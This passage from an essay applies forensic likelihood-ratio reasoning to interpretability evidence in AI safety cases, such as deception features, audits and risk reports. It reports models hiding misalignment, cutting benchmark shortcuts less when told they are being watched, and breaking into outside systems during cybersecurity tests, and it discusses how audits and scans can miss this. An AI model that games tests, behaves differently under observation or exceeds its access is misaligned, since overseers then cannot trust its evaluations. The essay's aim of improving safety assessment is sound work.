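A phrase on its own can hide large differences in weight. Likelihood ratios of 15 and 90 are both "moderate", but the first raises a prior probability of 5% to 44%, and the second raises it to 83%. Readers can also take a phrase to mean its opposite. Martire, Kemp and colleagues (2013), in *The Expression and Interpretation of Uncertain Forensic Science Evidence*, found that people who heard an expert report weak support for guilt tended to lower their estimate of guilt. A safety case should therefore state the number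 and, if it uses a phrase at all, use it only to explain the number.

### Leads and evaluations

ENFSI reserves this scale for evaluative reports, in which an examiner assesses how strongly the findings support one stated proposition over another. Examiners write investigative reports earlier, when the police want to know what happened or whom to look for. From a shoeprint, an examiner might advise them to look for a size 11 trainer of a certain model. That advice is useful even if thousands of people own the shoe, because its purpose is to direct the search. Once there is a suspect and a defence, someone has to assess how probable the print would be if another person had left it.

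A match can support an investigative conclusion, such as "read this transcript", or an evaluative one. A safety case that cites the match as a reason to believe the model deceived someone is using it evaluatively, so it needs both rates.

Problems arise when a team first uses a feature to suggest a hypothesis and then uses it as evidence for that hypothesis without noticing the change. Suppose the team finds that a "strategic manipulation" feature fired, reads the transcript with manipulation in mind, and then cites the feature as evidence that the model was manipulating someone. Because the feature suggested this explanation, the team may never have considered a rival. Before citing the match in the safety case, the team has to write down the rival explanation and find out how often the feature fires when that explanation is true.

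### Numbers without firm data

English judges have twice objected to likelihood ratios in criminal trials, for different reasons. In the first case, a jury convicted Denis Adams of rape when the only evidence against him was a DNA match. The prosecution put the probability of a chance match at one in 200 million. The victim had not picked Adams out at an identity parade, and his girlfriend gave him an alibi. The defence called the statistician Peter Donnelly, Balding's co-author on database searches, to show the jury how to weigh the evidence with Bayes' theorem.

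Philip Dawid sets out the calculation in *Bayes's Theorem and Weighing Evidence by Juries* (2002). He starts with prior odds of about one in 200,000, on the assumption that the attacker was probably a local man. The victim's failure to identify Adams has an LR of 1/9 and the alibi an LR of 1/2, so the odds of guilt are

$$200{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{200{,}000} \times \frac{1}{9} \times \frac{1}{2} \approx 56$$

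or a probability of 98%. If the match probability was one in 2 million, which the defence thought possible, the probability of guilt falls to 36%.

In *R v Adams* (1996) the Court of Appeal ordered a retrial because the judge had not properly told jurors how to weigh the evidence if they preferred not to use Bayes' theorem. It also said that the theorem plunges a jury into "inappropriate and unnecessary realms of theory and complexity". This objection has little force against using the theorem in a safety case, whose readers are mostly specialists with time to check a multiplication. In any case, an expert following ENFSI guidance would report only the likelihood ratio and leave the prior to the court.

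A more serious problem arose in *R v T* (2010), a murder case in which an examiner told the trial that there was a "moderate degree" of support for the view that the defendant's Nike trainers had left the prints at the scene. His notes, which the jury did not see, contained a calculation. One shoe in five in his laboratory's database had that sole pattern, which gave a factor of 5. He multiplied this by 10 for the size and 2 for the wear to get an LR of 100. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction. It held that nobody should use such a formula without a firm statistical base, which it thought DNA had and shoes did not. It also criticised the examiner for leaving the calculation out of his report.

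Ian Evett and other forensic scientists and statisticians replied in *Expressing Evaluative Opinions* (2011) that an expert who gives any opinion on the weight of evidence has to compare the same two probabilities, with or without a database. Their logic seems right, because an examiner who is forbidden to state a number still relies on a guess, which the word "moderate" hides. But the court had found a real weakness, since a laboratory's collection may not represent the shoes that people in the area were wearing. A developer that measures a feature's hit rate on staged lies has the same problem, because staged lies may not represent real ones.

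Steven Lund and Hari Iyer, statisticians at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, took the objection further in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, the 2017 paper with the two urns. They accept that a person making a decision should weigh the evidence with an LR. But that LR depends on the person's own assumptions, and Bayes' theorem gives a juror no basis for replacing it with an expert's. An expert who offers an LR should therefore show how much it would change under other reasonable assumptions. Lund and Iyer propose arranging the assumptions in a lattice, from strictest to loosest, and reporting the range of LRs at each level.

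For the running example, a small lattice might vary the assumptions about whether real concealment sets off the feature as often as staged concealment does, and about how much of the harmless text is about deception.

| Hit rate for real concealment | Ordinary work | 1 harmless transcript in 50 about deception | 1 in 10 about deception | All about deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90 | 45 | 15 | 1.8 |
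| 0.3 | 30 | 15 | 5 | 0.6 |

The same firing of a feature can be moderate evidence of deception or slight evidence of honesty, and a reader who saw only the 90 could not tell which.

Gittelson, Berger and colleagues answered in *A Response to "Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Evidence"* (2018) that nobody expects jurors to adopt an expert's LR as their own. Jurors hear it as an opinion, and the lawyers can question the data behind it. Taroni, Bozza and colleagues had already objected to ranges in *Dismissal of the Illusion of Uncertainty in the Assessment of a Likelihood Ratio* (2016). They argued that a probability itself expresses uncertainty, so an expert unsure of the hit rate should average over the possible values and report one LR. If the team thinks 0.9 and 0.3 are equally likely, the average is 0.6, and the LR in the second column is 30.

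Thirty is the right figure for a team that must act now on its own beliefs, but it is less useful to an outsider who thinks 0.3 is much more likely than 0.9, or who wants to know which experiment would settle the question. Because a safety case has many outside readers and no lawyer cross-examines its authors, Lund and Iyer's advice suits a safety case better than it may suit a court.

### "Likely, though not certain"

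Anthropic's recent risk reports are the closest published examples of safety cases that draw on interpretability. The February *Risk Report* (2026) argues that Claude Opus 4.6 has no dangerous goal that it pursues consistently across many situations. It relies on a clean alignment assessment, the model's limited ability to hide such a goal, and the claim that models trained this way are unlikely to have one.

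Interpretability contributes to all three parts of the argument, though no part depends on it alone. Researchers spent several person-weeks on open-ended investigation of the model's internal activity. Anthropic thinks it "likely, though not certain" that this investigation would have caught misaligned goals active in a broad variety of contexts. It does not think the investigation would likely catch misalignment that appears only in contexts nobody studied.

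A reader has to supply numbers to use these judgments in a calculation. Assuming the investigators would raise no false alarm about a harmless model, finding nothing has an LR between 0.4 and 0.1 if "likely" means a 60% to 90% chance of detection. For the context-dependent kind, a chance of detection below one half means an LR above 0.5, or less than 3 decibans of reassurance. A model that conceals something in ten transcripts in a million probably belongs to the context-dependent kind.

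Anthropic gives no hit rate or false-alarm rate for any feature in its account of this work, but it does report how whole audits performed on models that researchers had deliberately made to misbehave. An automated audit found 7 of 10 implanted quirks without human help. In another exercise, it ranked four subtly misaligned models below their normally trained counterparts every time. But when people briefly reviewed the results, they found concerning behaviour in all four misaligned models and, to a lesser degree, in all four counterparts. Anthropic attributes the counterparts' behaviour to how it had trained them. If the test is whether reviewers find concerning behaviour, its hit rate and false-alarm rate were both 4 in 4, so its LR was 1. The rankings were more informative, but a developer auditing a new model has no harmless counterpart to rank it against.

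The February argument also uses interpretability in a way that depends much less on labels. Researchers suppressed internal activity that might lead the model to believe it was being tested, and ran most of their important tests both with and without the suppression. If behaviour stays the same, this is evidence that the tests are informative, whatever the suppressed features are called. The evidence is weaker if the suppression did not work, so the team still has to check that it did.

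The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model, grades its claims more finely. One of its main claims, that unknown severe pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", has four lines of support. The alignment assessment and experience with earlier models each make such misalignment "unlikely", while the actual training processes and experience with deliberately bad training each make it "somewhat unlikely". None of these claims mentions interpretability by name. Interpretability findings presumably enter through the alignment assessment, as they did in February, so any single feature is several steps away from the conclusion.

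These supports can share a blind spot, as a feature's misses can, because a model able to hide its misalignment could produce both a clean history and a clean assessment. Anthropic addresses this in a separate claim, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and lists the possibility that they have more than it believes as a limitation. Suppose that a severely misaligned model would be able to hide from both checks with probability 0.1, and that otherwise each check would miss it one time in ten, independently. The LR for passing both is then

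$$0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.1^2 \approx 0.11$$

Passing one check alone has an LR of 0.19. Anyone who multiplied two of these would get 0.036 and overstate the reassurance threefold.

Overall risk ratings changed during the year. The February report put the risk of sabotage at "very low but not negligible". In April, Anthropic called the overall risk from Mythos Preview very low, but higher than for previous models. By September, in the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the alignment risk "low rather than very low", citing recent incidents in which models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. The rating changed because of these incidents, not because of a change in any internal reading. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that such assessments are ultimately "a function of vibes" because Anthropic gathers data and then decides by feel whether a threshold has been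 crossed. Mowshowitz objects to this method but tentatively agrees that the risk is still low.

Outside review can help with some of this. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the August argument about misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their work as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Reviewers who work from the document alone can find a gap in the reasoning, but they would need the transcripts to check a false-alarm rate.

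### Scoring the readouts from 1 to 10

Anthropic came closer to a measurement for Claude Mythos 5.2 by publishing the share of audit transcripts that scored 6 or more on its 10-point scale. At those scores, the readouts connect an internal state to a concrete choice. For evaluation awareness, the judge looks for a model that internally treats the situation as a test and lets this shape a substantive choice. According to cheema, 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

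The true share could be quite different. If the pipeline gives a high score to a share $h$ of the transcripts in which awareness really shaped a choice, and to a share $f$ of the others, then a reported share $q$ implies a true share of

$$t = \frac{q - f}{h - f}$$

If the pipeline has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the reported 43% implies a true share of about 45%. If the false-alarm rate is 30%, the true share is only about 22%. We can't tell from the scale's definitions which false-alarm rate is closer to the real one. To find out, Anthropic could run the pipeline on transcripts in which it controls whether the model suspects a test, for example by steering, and publish the hit and false-alarm rates. The rise from one model to the next is easier to trust than the level, if the pipeline's error rates stayed the same.

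cheema makes two other criticisms. The wording and incomplete results leave it unclear how common evaluation awareness is in the audit, and Anthropic offers little or no estimate of what the awareness does to the model's behaviour, in direction or in size. The second matters more for a safety case. A model that suspects a test in every transcript and behaves exactly as it would otherwise does no harm to the audit.

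An outside experiment suggests the effect can be large. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tested Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). In a test environment with a tempting shortcut, Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs. When peralice added one line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days, calls it very tentative, and chose this comparison because it looked the most telling, so the effect may not be this large elsewhere.

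Still, it shows that the 43% doesn't measure how much awareness changes the model's behavior. Suppose that in 43% of an audit's transcripts the model behaves as it did when told about the benchmark, and in the rest as it did when not told. The audit would record cheating in about 22% of transcripts, while the rate in ordinary use would be 34%. If awareness made no difference, the audit would be accurate even if the figure were still 43%.

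### From a match to the top claim

A safety case must also show how a single LR fits into a much longer argument. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking safety cases, partly to make that connection explicit. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022), they break the top claim into subclaims that together imply it, then break those down until the lowest subclaims rest directly on evidence.

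At the bottom of the case, they separate a claim about what was measured, such as "Feature 12 fired on this line", from a claim about what the measurement indicates, such as "the model was concealing something". To judge whether the evidence supports the second claim, they recommend a measure of confirmation, such as Good's weight of evidence (the logarithm of the likelihood ratio), because the posterior probability alone would mislead. Suppose a team is already 99% sure that its model is honest, and a feature that catches 5% of lies does not fire. The team is still 99% sure, but almost none of that confidence comes from the feature.

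Going up the argument, doubts accumulate. If every subclaim is needed for the top claim, the doubt about the top claim is at most the sum of the doubts about the subclaims:

$$1 - P(\text{top claim}) \le \sum_i \bigl(1 - P(\text{subclaim}_i)\bigr)$$

Suppose a safety case needs three subclaims: that the model has no disposition to deceive (5% doubt), that monitoring would stop any serious attempt (10%), and that the tested version is the one in use (1%). The doubt about the top-level claim is then at most 16%. If a search for deception features finds nothing, and that result has a likelihood ratio of 0.4, the first doubt falls to about 2% and the upper bound to about 13%. Improving the monitoring could then do more for this case than any further work on features, because monitoring accounts for 10 of the remaining 13 percentage points.

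This rule applies to subclaims that must all be true for the safety case to hold. The four supports in Anthropic's August argument all bear on one claim, so they can instead reinforce each other, to the extent that they don't share a weakness.

Bloomfield and Rushby also ask the team to look for defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false or a step might not follow. A match is naturally treated as a defeater. If a deception feature fires, that raises a doubt about the subclaim that the model has no disposition to deceive. The team has to investigate the doubt, then either answer it or record it as a remaining risk. How much work an answer needs depends on the LR. The team can't answer the doubt by deleting the match from the report or by noting that such features often fire.

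In *Assessing Confidence in Frontier AI Safety Cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried the method on an argument that a model could not help with cyberattacks. They found it difficult to put numbers on confidence, but thought that trying to do so improved the case. The result is modest, but it is a fair reason to try, because a team that has to write down a false-alarm rate soon learns whether it has one.

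### Features as a source of leads

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* that researchers have often used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for the wrong task. If researchers already know the concept, they can collect examples and train a detector directly on the model's activations, and simple methods like this tend to match or beat SAE features. An SAE is more useful when nobody knows what to look for, because it produces a list of candidate patterns without anyone having to name them first.

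The results on lie detection fit this view. Detectors gained little or nothing from using features instead of raw activations, but comparing concealing and confessing answers revealed features that a search for "deception" would have missed. In ENFSI's terms, this makes a feature better suited to investigation than to evaluation.

This advice is hard to follow in the cases a safety team fears most. The team can't train a detector on examples of a kind of deception nobody has seen, so an unexpected feature may be its only evidence. Without examples, the team also can't measure that feature's hit rate, but it can still use the feature to choose which text to read.

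A large Anthropic search that used no features illustrates that a screen can be a good source of leads but may establish little when it finds nothing more. Claude models had broken into real outside systems four times during cybersecurity tests that a configuration error had connected to the internet. An initial search of about 141,000 transcripts missed a set that included the fourth incident. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million (about 2%) that the scan flagged. This process found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

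The scan cut the reading needed for the investigation by 98%, but the evidence that there was no fifth incident rests on four known cases. Even if those cases were independent, finding all four is compatible with a miss rate of up to 53%. All four came from tests built by the same partner, so the scan may be much better at finding similar incidents than other kinds.

### An entry for the running example

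Suppose the team decides to cite its match. It has tested the feature on 60 transcripts in which researchers tempted a model to conceal something and it did, on 1,000 transcripts of ordinary work, and on 200 harmless transcripts about deception. With $h$ and $f$ as the two measured rates, on $n$ deceptive and $m$ harmless transcripts, an approximate 95% range for the LR is

$$\mathrm{LR} \times e^{\pm 1.96\,s}, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1-h}{nh} + \frac{1-f}{mf}}$$

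The entry might then look like this, with all its figures invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | Feature 1,204,417, labelled "concealed or deceptive actions", fired in one transcript of an agent at work |
| First proposition | In this transcript, the model was concealing something from someone |
| Second proposition | It was concealing nothing, and was either doing ordinary work or handling text about deception |
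| How we chose the feature | We named it before the review, after tests on other transcripts, and ran no other deception feature |
| Features that share the label | 240 in this dictionary have labels about deception or concealment, and six of those labels are nearly identical to this one |
| Hit rate | 54 of 60 staged cases of concealment (90%) |
| False-alarm rates | 10 of 1,000 transcripts of ordinary work (1%), and 100 of 200 harmless transcripts about deception (50%) |
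| LR against ordinary work | 90, with a range of 48 to 168 |
| LR against harmless text about deception | 1.8, with a range of 1.5 to 2.1 |
| LR against the second proposition as a whole | 5 to 60, or weak to moderate support for concealment |
| What this does not show | How probable concealment is, whether the model meant to mislead anyone, whether it is disposed to, or whether the version now in use would do the same |

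The range for the last LR, 5 to 60, is wider than sampling error can explain. The upper end assumes that one harmless transcript in 100 is about deception and that real concealment sets off the feature as often as staged concealment. The lower end assumes that one in ten is about deception and that real concealment sets off the feature 30% of the time. Running the feature on 100,000 ordinary transcripts would take little compute, and if it still fired on 1% of them, the first LR's range would narrow to between 81 and 100. The last LR's range would hardly change, because it depends on what users talk about and on how real concealment differs from the staged kind.

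The team should give the base rate next to the entry and keep it out of the LR. At 10 cases in a million, even an LR of 60 leaves the probability of concealment at about 0.06%, so the sensible next step is to read the transcript, which may also show which of the two narrower LRs applies. A reader who thinks real concealment would activate the feature only half as often as the staged cases did can halve the team's LRs.
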